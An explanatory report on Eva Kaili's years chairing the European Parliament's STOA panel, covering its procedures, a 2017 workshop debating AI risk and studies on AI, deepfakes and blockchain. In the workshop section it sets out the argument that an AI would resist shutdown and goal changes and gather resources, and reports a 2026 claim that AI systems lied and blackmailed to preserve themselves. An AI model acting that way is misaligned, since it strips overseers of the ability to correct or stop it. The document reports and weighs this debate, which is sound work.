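# Eva Kaili as chair of the European Parliament's science and technology panel (STOA)

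## What is STOA, and what did chairing it involve?

Eva Kaili is a Greek politician who sat in the European Parliament from 2014 to 2024. From 2017 until early 2022 she chaired the Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, still known as STOA after its original name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The panel is made up of Members of the European Parliament (MEPs), who commission studies from outside experts and hold public events to give their colleagues independent advice for legislating on new technology. In February 2020, with Kaili as chair, the panel made AI and other disruptive technologies one of its three priorities, alongside the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and quality of life.

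STOA can only advise and cannot write or amend laws. Paul Rübig, the Austrian MEP who chaired the panel before Kaili, reminded members on the day he was elected that they belonged to an advisory body, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel constituent meeting* (2014).

The idea dates from October 1985, when the Parliament adopted a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr on setting up such an office. Linkohr argued that committees and political groups had needs that only "an autonomous technology assessment office" could meet, according to an excerpt from his report in the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* by EPTA, the network of such offices across Europe. STOA opened in March 1987 as an 18-month pilot and became permanent in September 1988.

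By 2021 the panel had 27 members from 11 of the Parliament's committees, according to the European Parliament's *STOA Annual Report 2021* (2022). Six of them, including the chair and both vice-chairs, sat on the committee for industry, research and energy. Members serve for two and a half years, half a parliamentary term, and can serve again. Their meetings are open to the public and streamed online. Any MEP may take part, but only panel members can vote, according to the Parliament's *History and mission* page.

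### From a proposal to a list of options

Any MEP or body of the Parliament can propose a study. According to the European Parliament's *Projects* page, the panel considers the proposal's relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its fit with the panel's priorities, and what evidence on the subject already exists. The panel may accept the proposal, change it, merge it with another or reject it.

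The agenda for 14 September 2017, in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel meeting* (2017), listed three such proposals: the economic return on the Galileo satellite system, internet addiction, and "Algorithmic opportunities and accountability". Galileo, harmful internet use and algorithms were later among the subjects STOA worked on in that parliamentary term.

A study on hybrid threats, published in 2021, shows the later steps. Hybrid threats are attempts by states or other groups to disrupt a democracy using a mix of methods, often digital ones. The Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, which is not one of the 11 committees that nominate panel members, asked for a study of how governments can use communication to counter hybrid threats. Ivars Ijabs, a Latvian MEP, became its lead Panel member, the MEP who sponsors a study or event. Work began in October 2019.

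The Scientific Foresight Unit, a team in the Parliament's research service, carries out the panel's decisions. It mostly contracts out the research to universities, institutes, laboratories, consultancies or individual researchers, and MEPs do not write the studies. The hybrid threats study opens with theory, followed by a series of cases. For each case, it describes the geopolitical setting, the threat, how the target used communication to respond, and the outcome. It ends with policy options, the alternative measures that a STOA study sets out for legislators.

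The panel heard the results on 20 November 2020, and STOA published the study in March 2021, about 17 months after the start. Sometimes publication comes first, as with a study on automation and work that came out in January 2021 and reached the panel a month later. STOA often condenses the options into a short separate brief. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A new STOA Panel for the new European Parliament* (2014) called these briefs STOA's core function.

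Other MEPs then decide whether to use the result. The annual report lists the committees and draft laws to which each study is relevant. These lists indicate what STOA hoped to inform, but they are weak evidence that a study changed anything.

### Two methods

Most of STOA's studies are technology assessments, which examine the effects a technology has or may have on society in order to inform policy. STOA uses them for technologies that experts already understand fairly well. One typical study, from 2021, maps the ways an online platform can be legally liable, including for illegal material that users upload. It then sets out six options that legislators could combine, ordered by how far each would intervene, from leaving the law alone, through self-regulation, to new legislation.

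STOA uses scientific foresight for technologies whose course is much less certain, exploring several possible futures in a structured way rather than predicting one. Its foresight projects look 20 to 50 years ahead and deliberately include unlikely developments. The researchers consult a wide range of stakeholders, then examine where existing law might fail in the futures they have described. One of the two foresight projects STOA finished in 2018 dealt with 3D bio-printing for medicine and for human enhancement, according to EANpages' *Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) Panel*.

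The line between technology assessment and foresight is not sharp. STOA classed a 2021 study of the battlefield of 2040 as technology assessment, though its subject was about two decades away. STOA classed 17 of the 21 studies it published that year as technology assessment and four as foresight.

### Money and staff

All this is a small operation. For 2021 the Parliament allowed up to €650,000 for STOA's activities. STOA committed €428,120 of it, or 66%, to 17 projects and to related costs such as workshops and peer review. Two of the 17 were new studies under a standing contract with a pool of 18 contractors, and that contract took 41.2% of the money. The other 15 were direct contracts, each negotiated with a single candidate, and together they took 40.5%. That works out at roughly €88,000 for each of the two larger studies and under €12,000 for each of the others. (The 17 projects launched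 in 2021 are not the same set as the 21 studies published that year, many of which began earlier.)

STOA had about 15 staff at the end of 2021, not counting trainees, according to the staff list in the European Parliament's annual report. Five of them ran the European Science-Media Hub, STOA's service for journalists and science communicators.

### Who decides what

The whole panel chooses the studies, and the chair has one of its 27 votes. Beyond that, the chair mostly runs meetings. On 6 July 2017, for example, Kaili opened the session and proposed adding a visit to the EU's cybersecurity agency in Athens to the agenda. Nobody asked for further changes, so she declared the agenda adopted, according to the draft minutes in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel meeting* (2017). The chair also speaks for STOA at its events and in its publications. This probably gives a chair more influence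 than a single vote would, though it is hard to say how much.

The STOA Bureau consists of the chair, the two vice-chairs and the Parliament Vice-President responsible for STOA. It leads the panel politically, but the full panel decides what STOA does. The Vice-President is automatically a member of the panel and presides when it elects its leaders. The Dutch text of the European Parliament's *STOA-reglement* (2019) shows that the responsible Vice-President also submitted the draft of STOA's new rules, which the Parliament's own Bureau (its President and Vice-Presidents) adopted in April 2019.

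Lead members have a say over individual studies and events, and the lead member is often someone other than the chair. In 2021 Kaili was lead member for the studies on automation and work and on online platforms, and she shared the lead on deepfakes with the Bulgarian MEP Ivo Hristov. Christian Ehler, a German MEP and First Vice-Chair, led the study of platform liability, and Ijabs led two on security. So Kaili did not necessarily sponsor every study that STOA published while she was chair, and the findings are the authors' own either way.

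### Kaili's posts at STOA

Kaili joined STOA's leadership in her first months as an MEP. On 22 October 2014 the panel elected her First Vice-Chair under Rübig. Political groups nominated the candidates, and each of the three posts had only one. Kaili was absent at first, so a colleague from her group, the Socialists and Democrats, confirmed that she was willing, and she accepted when she arrived. In a short introduction she named cloud computing as a priority and stressed the importance of communicating STOA's work well.

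The leadership comes up for election again halfway through each five-year term, and in 2017 Kaili and Rübig in effect swapped roles. By 18 May she was chair and he was First Vice-Chair, according to the minutes in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel meeting* (2017). Kuljanic and Millar reported for the Parliament's research service that, after the 2019 European elections, a new panel met on 24 October and kept her as chair, with Ehler and Ijabs as vice-chairs. During this second period, STOA set up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and an International Advisory Board of outside experts.

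On 18 January 2022 the Parliament elected Kaili one of its 14 Vice-Presidents. She took over responsibility for STOA from Ewa Kopacz, a Polish MEP, so she stayed in the STOA Bureau in a different role.

Sources disagree on whether her time as chair ended in 2021 or 2022. She signed the annual report for 2021 as "STOA Chair (2017-2021)", which fits a report on a calendar year and a half-term that had just ended. But the same report lists her as chair on 31 December 2021, and the panel did not elect her successor, Ehler, until 10 March 2022, according to EuChemS's *Christian Ehler is the new STOA chair*. The most sensible end date is January 2022, when she became a Vice-President.

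Some sources were still calling her STOA's chair in November 2022, eight months after Ehler had taken over the post. This is probably because she was still one of the panel's four leaders and people use the title loosely. Even *Linking tech, science & policy* (Filote and Furman, 2024), from the Parliament's own research service, calls all four members of the STOA Bureau "panel chairs". When she spoke about STOA during most of 2022, she did so as Vice-President.

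### The change of name

The panel took its present name while Kaili was chair. The agenda for 15 March 2018, in the European Parliament's *STOA Panel meeting* (2018), is still headed "Science and Technology Options Assessment". By the October 2019 election, the research service was using "Panel for the Future of Science and Technology". EANpages uses the new name in describing the annual report for 2018, which suggests the name had changed by the time that report came out. The new STOA rules of April 2019 date from this period and may have prompted the change, but that is a guess from the dates.

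Kaili is also said to have asked for the new name. This is plausible, since she was chair throughout the period, but unconfirmed. If the name did change with the new rules, the responsible Vice-President formally proposed it and the Parliament's Bureau decided on it, so Kaili could not have made the change herself.

### How her role ended

Belgian police arrested Kaili on 9 December 2022 in an inquiry into alleged corruption and money laundering linked to Qatar. On 13 December the Parliament voted by 625 to 1, with two abstentions, to remove her as Vice-President, which also ended her role at STOA. She denies all the charges. In February 2026 a Belgian appeal court rejected defence arguments that the investigation was flawed, and found that it had not breached her parliamentary immunity. The inquiry was still active in June, when Belgium issued a warrant for former commissioner Avramopoulos,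 according to Euronews' *Belgium issues arrest warrant for ex-commissioner Avramopoulos* (2026). Newpost's *Εύα Καϊλή* (2026) reports that a Milan court had shelved the matter in Italy in October, and that Kaili said the affair increasingly looked like a judicial scandal. As of early December 2026 there is no report of a trial or verdict in her case.

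## What did STOA hear in 2017 about whether to fear AI?

On 19 October 2017, in Kaili's first year as chair, STOA held a workshop in Brussels called "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?". Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who argues that violence has declined over the long run, gave the keynote. Four academics from different fields then debated whether advanced AI could endanger humanity. The European Parliamentary Research Service published their essays in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* in March 2018.

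The workshop was María Teresa Giménez Barbat's project, not Kaili's. Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP from the liberal group, asked STOA to hold it, according to her foreword to *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (2018), the Spanish edition of the essays by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues. She also chaired it as lead Panel member.

Kaili gave the welcome address. According to Boucher and Lawrie (2017), in *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?*, she wanted the EU to be at the forefront of working out the possible benefits and harms of new technologies. Boucher and Lawrie give her address one sentence, which could apply to almost any technology and takes no side on whether AI is dangerous. She wrote nothing for the collection.

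Giménez Barbat was less neutral. In her foreword, she warned politicians against legislating for problems that do not exist. She blamed an ancestral bias towards pessimism for the fear that a superintelligence, an AI that clearly outperforms people across the whole range of thinking, would inevitably turn on humanity. But two of her four panellists took that danger seriously, and a third's optimism depended on avoiding it.

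### Pinker's case for optimism

In his keynote, Pinker used long-run measures of human wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. That general trend is weak evidence about AI, because the measures reflect how people coped with past dangers, and a new technology may bring dangers of a different kind.

Pinker argued about AI more directly in the debate. The fullest account comes from an opponent on the panel, the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, so it may not show Pinker at his best. In *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, Häggström (2017) writes that Pinker worried that the public already had nuclear war and climate change to think about, and that one more global threat might make people give up. Häggström granted that Pinker might have a point, but replied that if the risk is real, staying silent means ignoring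 something that could kill everyone.

Pinker also pointed out that the Millennium bug had caused no catastrophe, which shows only that some alarms are false. He said the AI in disaster stories had a typically male psychology, and suggested that AI could just as well turn out compassionate. On military AI, he thought only a madman would build a swarm of robots that used face recognition to attack people, and that large teams, not lone geniuses, do today's engineering. Häggström countered in his essay with the Manhattan Project, in which a very large team built the atomic bomb.

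### Bentley: general intelligence will not emerge

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought there was nothing to fear because the dangerous kind of AI would never exist. He told the workshop that superintelligence "is not going to emerge" and that it was "entirely irrational" even to conceive that it would. He defends this view in his essay with three "laws" of AI.

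His first law is that intelligence grows only under the pressure of hard and varied problems. A police system for reading number plates would never become cleverer than its job requires, even if it could modify itself. This is a reasonable argument that an AI's intelligence won't grow rapidly by accident, but developers can deliberately give an AI hard and varied problems and have strong commercial reasons to do so.

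The second law is that each kind of problem needs its own structure, so adding more computers or simulated neurons is not enough. Bentley cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that no algorithm outperforms all others on all problems. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including those with no pattern to find. Häggström objected that it therefore does not apply to the actual world, which has plenty of patterns. He also pointed to the human brain as proof that open-ended problem-solvers can exist. Bentley would presumably reply that the brain is a collection of many specialised structures, as he says in the essay. That makes such a system hard to build, but not necessarily impossible.

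Bentley's better evidence is a failed prediction. In 1961 Claude Shannon, a founder of computer science, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. In a 2017 survey, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task within 45 years, and Bentley thought this forecast would prove as inaccurate as Shannon's.

### The testing argument

Bentley's third law is that intelligence requires exhaustive testing. Any small change to a design can destroy its existing abilities, and developers have no mathematical way to predict which ones. So they must test each new version on every likely variation of the problem.

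He illustrates the burden with an AI that sorts objects into two classes. If it uses only colour and can tell ten colours apart, there are 10 kinds of object to test. A second feature with ten possible values raises that to 10 × 10 = 100, and 100 such features give 10^100. In general, n features with k values each give k^n kinds of object.

Faster computers would not solve the developers' problem. Bentley mentions the usual rule that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Each extra feature multiplies the cases by ten, so computers would need a little over three doublings, or about five years, to catch up.

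The arithmetic is right, but the premise that only exhaustive testing will do is flawed. Häggström (2018) replied in *A spectacularly uneven AI report* that all engineering projects resort to "partial testing". He asked Bentley to work out how many cases Microsoft would have had to test before releasing the latest version of Word. A single page of 2,000 characters, each drawn from 100 symbols, allows 100^2000, or 10^4000, different texts. Bentley's own example also involves partial testing. He notes that Google had driven its autonomous cars about 2.8 million kilometres by June 2016, which is nowhere near enough to cover every situation a car could meet.

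Partial testing works when cases have something in common. If the 100 features do not affect one another, engineers can check the ten values of each separately, which takes 1,000 tests. *Exponential Contingency Explosion* (2022) similarly distinguishes highly connected systems, where the number of contingencies grows exponentially with complexity, from loosely connected ones, where it grows only linearly. It adds that expert design and intelligent testing can reduce unexpected outcomes in both. Random sampling also helps. If an AI passes all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000, however many cases exist. This holds only if the sample resembles what the AI will meet in use, and one failure in 1,000 is far too many for a car that has to recognise obstacles.

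Bentley had a point about trust, since nobody can fully vouch for a complex AI. But his conclusion was about what people can build, and a company can release a very capable system that it has only partly tested. If anything, his argument is a reason for more concern about advanced AI.

### Häggström: an uncertain risk still matters

Häggström, who teaches at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, divided the danger into two questions, whether superintelligence will come and what it would do. Bentley disputed the danger on the first question, and Pinker disputed it on the second.

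Häggström argued that a more intelligent arrangement of matter than the human brain should be possible, because the brain is a physical object and evolution is unlikely to have hit on the best possible design. He thought a computer could probably simulate it. He mostly argued that the timing was uncertain, and cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers in which the median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, with answers spread across the century and beyond.

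For the second part he relied on a theory he names after the researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It first claims that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have a goal that people find idiotic, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It also claims that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. The paperclip machine would have a reason to resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to survive, because it can't make paperclips when it is off. It would also have reasons to acquire resources and improve itself, and it would resist a change of goal because it would judge the new goal by how many paperclips would result. People would therefore have to get the goals right before the machine became superintelligent, and Häggström thought that work might take decades.

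Pinker heard a version of this argument at the workshop. Minutes later he said that a machine with the goal of survival would do anything to survive, and that the way to avoid this was "don't build such stupid systems!" (quoted in Häggström, 2019, *Some notes on Pinker's response to Phil Torres*). His remark misses the argument's point that survival becomes a goal without anyone choosing it.

Häggström's argument is weakest in assuming that an advanced AI would pursue one fixed goal relentlessly. Real systems might not, and he accepted that the theory was open to revision. He also gave no probability of catastrophe. He argued that even a small or poorly understood chance deserves attention when the stakes are this high. That seems right, but it can't establish how much attention, because the same argument applies to many imagined disasters.

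Häggström regards both optimism and pessimism as distortions of the evidence, but in his essay he accepted a "rational" optimism, which means accepting that the future "is not written in stone" and acting as though today's choices matter. He still held that view in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink* (Häggström, 2024).

### Brundage and Metzinger: what to do in the meantime

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, called his position conditional optimism. He asked how good the results of AI could be if people first solved the main problems: keeping AI systems under human control, preventing a dangerous concentration of power, and avoiding a race in which developers neglect safety. He did not predict that AI would turn out well.

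He therefore expected AI to speed up work of every kind, including science, and to help people cooperate. Countries often fail to agree on arms control because they cannot check on one another. AI could monitor compliance, perhaps by analysing encrypted data that no person ever sees. It could also support a society in which nobody has to work and living standards are high.

Brundage's argument depends heavily on its condition that people have already solved the problems the other speakers were arguing about. He said only that he knew of no reason why the political ones should be impossible to solve. Some of the benefits he described could also do harm. As he recognised, the surveillance that verifies a treaty could keep a dictatorship in power.

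Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, wanted to treat AI as a problem of risk management instead of choosing between optimism and pessimism. He made 15 recommendations to the EU, beginning with a European charter on AI that would lead to a global one. Without common rules, he argued, companies would move research to countries with lax safety standards, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He also wanted the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons and to study an unconditional basic income.

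Metzinger's most unusual proposal was that the EU ban all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so. He argued that a conscious machine might suffer and that its makers could copy it in huge numbers, yet it would have no legal status and nobody to represent it. He called for the ban again at another Brussels debate in July 2018, according to Van Hove (2018).

A regulator would struggle to say which research to stop under the part of the ban about risk, because nobody knows which systems could be conscious. Metzinger wanted the EU to fund work on that question, but some of that work might fall under the ban. A ban in Europe alone might also push the research abroad, the problem his charter was meant to solve. He considered a global agreement very unlikely under current incentives.

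### The quarrel over Bentley's essay

Häggström reviewed the collection on his blog within days of its publication. He praised Brundage and Metzinger and called Bentley's chapter "abysmally bad". He had five more objections besides those on testing and the No Free Lunch theorem.

Bentley wrote as if he spoke for AI developers generally, although surveys showed they were divided and leading researchers such as Stuart Russell took the risk seriously. He attacked the idea that faster computers alone would produce superintelligence, which Häggström said no serious thinker held. He claimed there was no evidence that a superintelligence would want to harm people, but didn't answer the theory he had heard Häggström present. He also said that people are terrible at predicting the future, yet he was certain about it himself. These criticisms are fair, and the last is especially hard to answer.

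Häggström's remaining objection was that Bentley was simply offended on behalf of his hard-working colleagues. This is a guess about Bentley's motives, and Häggström had rightly criticised Pinker for guessing at the motives of people who study AI risk.

Pinker, by contrast, tweeted that he "especially" recommended the essay and that he made similar arguments in his book *Enlightenment Now*. He had already praised the whole collection as "superb" in a blurb quoted by Boucher (2018) in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*. Bentley does not appear to have replied to Häggström in print.

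STOA did not take a side. Philip Boucher, who ran the project for the Scientific Foresight Unit, wrote in his introduction that any single rational position would be more nuanced than unbridled optimism or paralysing fear. A year later, in *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019), he leaned towards the sceptics on the most extreme scenario, calling self-replicating robots with extreme implications for humanity "a speculated and unlikely future". He wrote STOA's broader overview of AI in 2020.

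### How the predictions stand in 2026

Bentley's claim that each new problem needs its own specially designed algorithm has held up poorly. Häggström (2021), in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument*, pointed to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which improved on its predecessor, GPT-2, by being bigger, without any new methods. That is hard to reconcile with Bentley's second law. By 2026 a single general-purpose model can translate, write software and do mathematics. But language models are not evidence about the physical tasks, such as washing dishes, on his list of things no single AI could do.

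His main prediction was that a superintelligence would never emerge. Nobody has built one in the nine years since, but that is too short a time to test the prediction.

MEPs have since heard much starker warnings than most of those in 2017. In February 2026 Stuart Russell told a meeting of MEPs in Brussels that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. He said AI systems had already shown themselves willing to lie and blackmail to preserve their existence, which is close to what Häggström had predicted from theory. If Russell is right, Pinker's advice not to build such systems is harder to follow than it sounds. Russell also said most experts put the chance of human extinction at between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. PauseAI's account names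 no survey for that range, so it is safer to treat it as Russell's summary than as an established consensus.

The MEPs it quotes largely agreed with him. Brando Benifei called loss of control a real threat, and Saskia Bricmont saw momentum towards a moratorium on AI development. But PauseAI campaigns for such a moratorium and its chief executive spoke at the meeting, so these MEPs may not be typical of the Parliament.

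## What did STOA produce on AI and blockchain under Kaili?

STOA's broadest work on AI from Kaili's years as chair is a June 2020 overview by Philip Boucher, the official who had run the project on whether to fear AI. Three studies that Kaili led or co-led followed in 2021, on automation and work, online platforms, and deepfakes. STOA also published two main works on blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and whose past entries are very hard to change. In the same period, it set up an AI centre and a board of outside advisers. STOA later said its work had contributed to the AI Act, the EU law that regulates AI by level of risk.

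### An overview of AI for legislators

*Artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2020) sorted AI into three waves. In the first, human experts write rules for a computer to follow. In the second, machine learning, the computer works out its own rules from data. The third wave is speculative and includes artificial general intelligence, which could behave intelligently in a wide range of situations rather than only in one niche, such as chess.

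Boucher wrote that general AI was "not possible with current technology". The systems of 2020 needed far more examples than a person does to learn something, and what they learned carried over badly to other tasks. He thought only a fundamental change of approach could overcome these limits, however quickly existing methods improved. More exotic routes, such as copying a human brain in software, also looked distant. Copying a brain would mean simulating about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections in real time.

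That view was defensible in June 2020 but already starting to become outdated. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented at about the same time, could learn some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, and its successors can do far more. If these models use the same methods on a larger scale, as Häggström thought GPT-3 did, Boucher underestimated how far those methods could go.

Boucher devoted a single paragraph to runaway AI, meaning AI that takes over its own development and escapes human control, and cited Häggström's essay for the paperclip example. He wrote that the AI of 2020 posed no such risk but agreed with Häggström, though much less urgently, that even a very small chance of disaster deserved some preparation.

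Boucher was more concerned with AI already in use, and saw a danger in using it too much as well as too little. He cited experiments in which people reversed their own correct decisions to agree with a system that was wrong. A tool that only gives advice can therefore end up making the decisions. This is a problem for any law that relies on human oversight, because a supervisor who always agrees with the system won't catch its errors.

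The overview ends with more than 100 possible measures, from competition rules to the language people use about AI. Boucher did not rank them or offer them as a package. That suits an introduction, but it leaves MEPs without guidance on what to do first. The overview's influence is also hard to test, because almost any law on AI would match something on the list.

### Automation and online platforms

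The study of automation and work reviewed existing research and compared digital technology with earlier technological change. According to STOA's *Annual Report 2021* (2022), the study found that digital technology would not necessarily destroy jobs, but might not bring more or better ones either. It identified the unequal distribution of gains and risks as the threat.

Its policy options therefore went beyond retraining to a "digital social contract" based on industrial democracy and social partnership. In practice that means giving workers and their unions more say in how employers use new technology. The study is more useful on who makes those decisions than on the future of jobs. Its conclusion about jobs is sensible but hard to prove wrong, because it fits almost any future level of employment.

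The platforms study covered a problem Boucher had also described. A service with many users collects more data, uses the data to improve, and attracts more users. People who leave a social network lose access to everyone on it, which makes it hard for a competitor to enter the market.

The study found evidence that platforms had positive economic and social effects, but also problems that EU rules did not fully address. It called for stronger enforcement and regulation, with options on competition, working conditions, risks to consumers and the environment. STOA published it in March 2021, three months after the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed its two main laws on platforms. This was too late to affect the drafts, but the study could still inform MEPs' amendments.

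### Deepfakes

The third study, *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen and colleagues, 2021), drew on a review of existing research and policy, interviews with nine experts and an expert review of its policy options. It defined deepfakes as realistic audio or visual media, made with AI, in which people appear to say or do things they never said or did.

One common way to make deepfakes uses two neural networks that improve by competing with each other. One produces fake images and the other tries to detect them. Van Huijstee and colleagues warned that small changes in how someone makes a deepfake can make detection software much less reliable, as can the compression that social media platforms apply to video.

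The harm can also spread beyond the person in the video. A faked video statement by a politician may damage their party and then an election. The researchers cite evidence that the mere existence of deepfakes makes people distrust information in general, including true information. Pornographic deepfakes made without consent seem to target women almost exclusively.

STOA's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (2021) sets out policy options for five aspects of a deepfake: the technology behind it, its creation, its circulation, the person it targets and its audience. The short brief that accompanied the study lists 30 options, one of which later appeared in the AI Act.

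The Commission's draft Act of April 2021 required people who used AI to make a deepfake to label it, but somebody who wants to deceive people will not add a label. The brief suggested also requiring the companies that make the tools to build labelling in. Article 50(2) of the final Act similarly requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market.

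The law matches the option, but this does not show that the option influenced it. Watermarking was a well-known idea, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave legislators their own reasons to put duties on the makers of generative AI. Showing influence would require more direct evidence, such as an amendment that cites the study or an account from someone who drafted the article.

There is better evidence of influence on a different passage. In May 2023 the Parliament's report on the draft Act proposed a new definition of a deepfake, which Knowledge Ecology International's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces. Both this definition and STOA's begin with "manipulated or synthetic" content, then describe people appearing to say or do things they did not, and end with "techniques, including machine learning and deep learning". The definitions are so similar that whoever drafted the amendment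 probably borrowed from the study, or from another text that shared its wording. The final Act replaced the proposed definition with a broader one that also covers fake objects, places and events.

Legislators passed over other options, such as classing deepfake tools in general as high risk, but the EU later returned to some of them. The brief had suggested banning certain uses, such as non-consensual pornography, and in July 2026 the EU banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The brief had also asked for clearer guidance on labels, and the Commission has now drafted guidelines on the Act's transparency duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The brief listed 30 options, so a few matches after five years are to be expected.

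### Blockchain and the right to erasure

STOA's introduction to blockchain, *How blockchain technology could change our lives*, also by Boucher, came out on 20 February 2017. Work on it must have begun under Rübig, so it is only loosely a product of Kaili's chairmanship. It covers eight areas where blockchain might have a large effect and the policy problems that could arise in each. In May, with Kaili as chair, STOA and the Commission held a public blockchain workshop.

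*How blockchain technology could change our lives* (Boucher, 2017) described a blockchain as a list of every transaction ever made in some domain. All the users hold the list, so no middleman controls access to it. The transactions are grouped into blocks, and each block includes a hash of the previous one, which is a short code that a computer calculates from that previous block's contents. Altering a single character in an old block changes its hash and breaks the link to the next block. Anyone who tampered with a block would have to recalculate every later block and then get the other computers to accept the new version.

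This protects the record against fraud, but it conflicts with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Suppose a company puts a customer's phone number on a blockchain, and the customer later validly asks to have it erased. The company can delete its own copy but not the copies on everyone else's computers.

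Keeping the phone number in an ordinary database and putting only its hash on the blockchain does not fully solve this problem. The company can delete the number, but someone with the hash can recover it by hashing every possible number until one matches. A ten-digit number has 10^10 possible values, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Ferrari, reporting on a separate workshop on blockchain and the GDPR, noted that hashing and encryption do not necessarily make data anonymous, so the GDPR still applies.

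The company can make the phone number harder to recover by combining it with a long random number before hashing, and destroying the random number when the customer asks for erasure. If the random number has 128 bits, there are about 3 × 10^38 possibilities for each phone number, far too many to try. The GDPR does not define "erasure", so whether this counts is a legal question.

STOA commissioned the legal scholar Michèle Finck to examine the wider conflict. Finck (2019) found that blockchains also fit badly with the rule that organisations should collect no more data than they need. The GDPR assumes that somebody is in charge of the data, but on a blockchain it may be hard to say who, according to the summary of STOA's *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation* (2019).

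In *Policy options*, Finck writes that each use of blockchain needs its own assessment, and that the technology may even help with some of the GDPR's aims. She does not conclude that blockchains in general break the law or comply with it. Judging each use separately seems right, because a few banks that run a private blockchain together could agree to rewrite an entry, while thousands of strangers on a public one probably could not. But this approach leaves a company unsure whether its own design is lawful until a regulator or court decides.

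Her first policy option was therefore guidance from data protection authorities to give the industry more legal certainty, according to Digital Watch's *European Parliament’s Panel for the Future of Science and Technology issues study*. The other two were codes of conduct with certification, and research funding. None of the three required a change to the GDPR.

Kaili pursued the Parliament's October 2018 resolution on blockchain as a member of the industry committee, not as STOA's chair. Unlike a STOA study, a resolution is a political position that MEPs vote on.

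### The Centre for AI and its partners

STOA launched its Centre for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI) on 19 December 2019, and Kaili announced it at a workshop on 29 January 2020. Kritikos (2020) wrote in *Artificial intelligence made in Europe* that the centre would coordinate work on AI, provide expertise, give the public a place to debate the technology and set global standards. Setting global standards was never realistic for part of such a small advisory body.

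C4AI seems to have been more a programme than an institution. STOA counted its 2021 events and studies on AI, including those Kaili led, as the centre's work. At one event, a workshop on ethics in March 2021, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for more sharing of knowledge and data for the public good. The centre also helped MEPs follow draft laws, and its web page had a glossary, an overview of legislation and a collection of publications. An archived list from STOA (2021) includes papers from before the centre existed, such as the 2018 essays on whether to fear AI.

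The centre's main partner was the parliamentary network of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The panel agreed to the partnership on 11 September 2020, and the two sides announced it on 2 December at an online meeting attended by 120 members of parliament from around the world. García Higuera (2020) wrote in *STOA and the OECD Global Parliamentary Network join forces* that the partnership would include a "Legislative Observatory on AI" and joint communication projects.

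The partners made a video and, in the first half of 2021, three podcasts on international cooperation, innovation and regulation, and putting AI ethics into practice. Kaili took part in the first podcast. STOA then described the programme as complete, but its account for 2021 does not mention the observatory. The partnership's known output is modest, though it may have helped legislators in different countries get to know one another, which is hard to measure.

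STOA also supported the Athens Roundtable on AI and the rule of law, a conference held on 6 December 2021 and organised by two outside groups, The Future Society and ELONtech. It covered human rights, technical standards, civil liability and how companies can comply with regulation. The STOA annual report lists it among events that the panel "co-hosted or gave its patronage to", but does not specify which.

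The centre's name appears to have fallen out of use. STOA's current web page, *AI-related activities*, dates from after the AI Act took effect in August 2024 and does not mention C4AI. The page still brings together studies, events and information on AI, which was the centre's most practical function. It is unclear whether STOA formally closed the centre.

### The advisory board and the draft AI Act

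In July 2020 the panel decided to appoint an International Advisory Board, mainly for its work on AI, to serve until the parliamentary term ended in 2024. The board had 31 members from universities, companies, think tanks, civil society and international organisations, and Kaili chaired it. After an introductory meeting in February 2021, it discussed the Commission's draft AI Act with the panel on 24 June.

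*STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Boucher and Pierer, 2021) reports that the board's members broadly supported the draft but raised several problems. The draft listed the techniques that count as AI and the uses that count as high-risk. Several participants thought these lists would soon be out of date, and some suggested general criteria instead. The Commission could update the lists, but it would always be catching up. General criteria would stay current longer, though they would leave companies less certain about which rules apply to them.

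Some participants doubted that classifying AI uses by risk would catch cumulative harms. One recommendation on a social network does little damage, but billions of them might have an effect as serious as a high-risk system's. Others saw a missed opportunity to deal with general-purpose AI. This was a good objection, because a law that classifies AI by its use is hard to apply to a system with many uses.

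The board also discussed enforcement. A company that checks its own product has a conflict of interest, but it may not want to hand its data and algorithms to the authorities. Some participants therefore favoured independent auditors. Others wanted consumers to be able to complain and objected that the draft banned harmful manipulation only when it was intentional.

Boucher and Pierer do not say who made which point. Knowing this would have helped MEPs judge the advice, because the board included companies as well as civil society groups. For example, a warning that the rules might discourage open-source developers means something different coming from a company that sells AI than from an independent academic.

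### Did STOA's work shape the AI Act?

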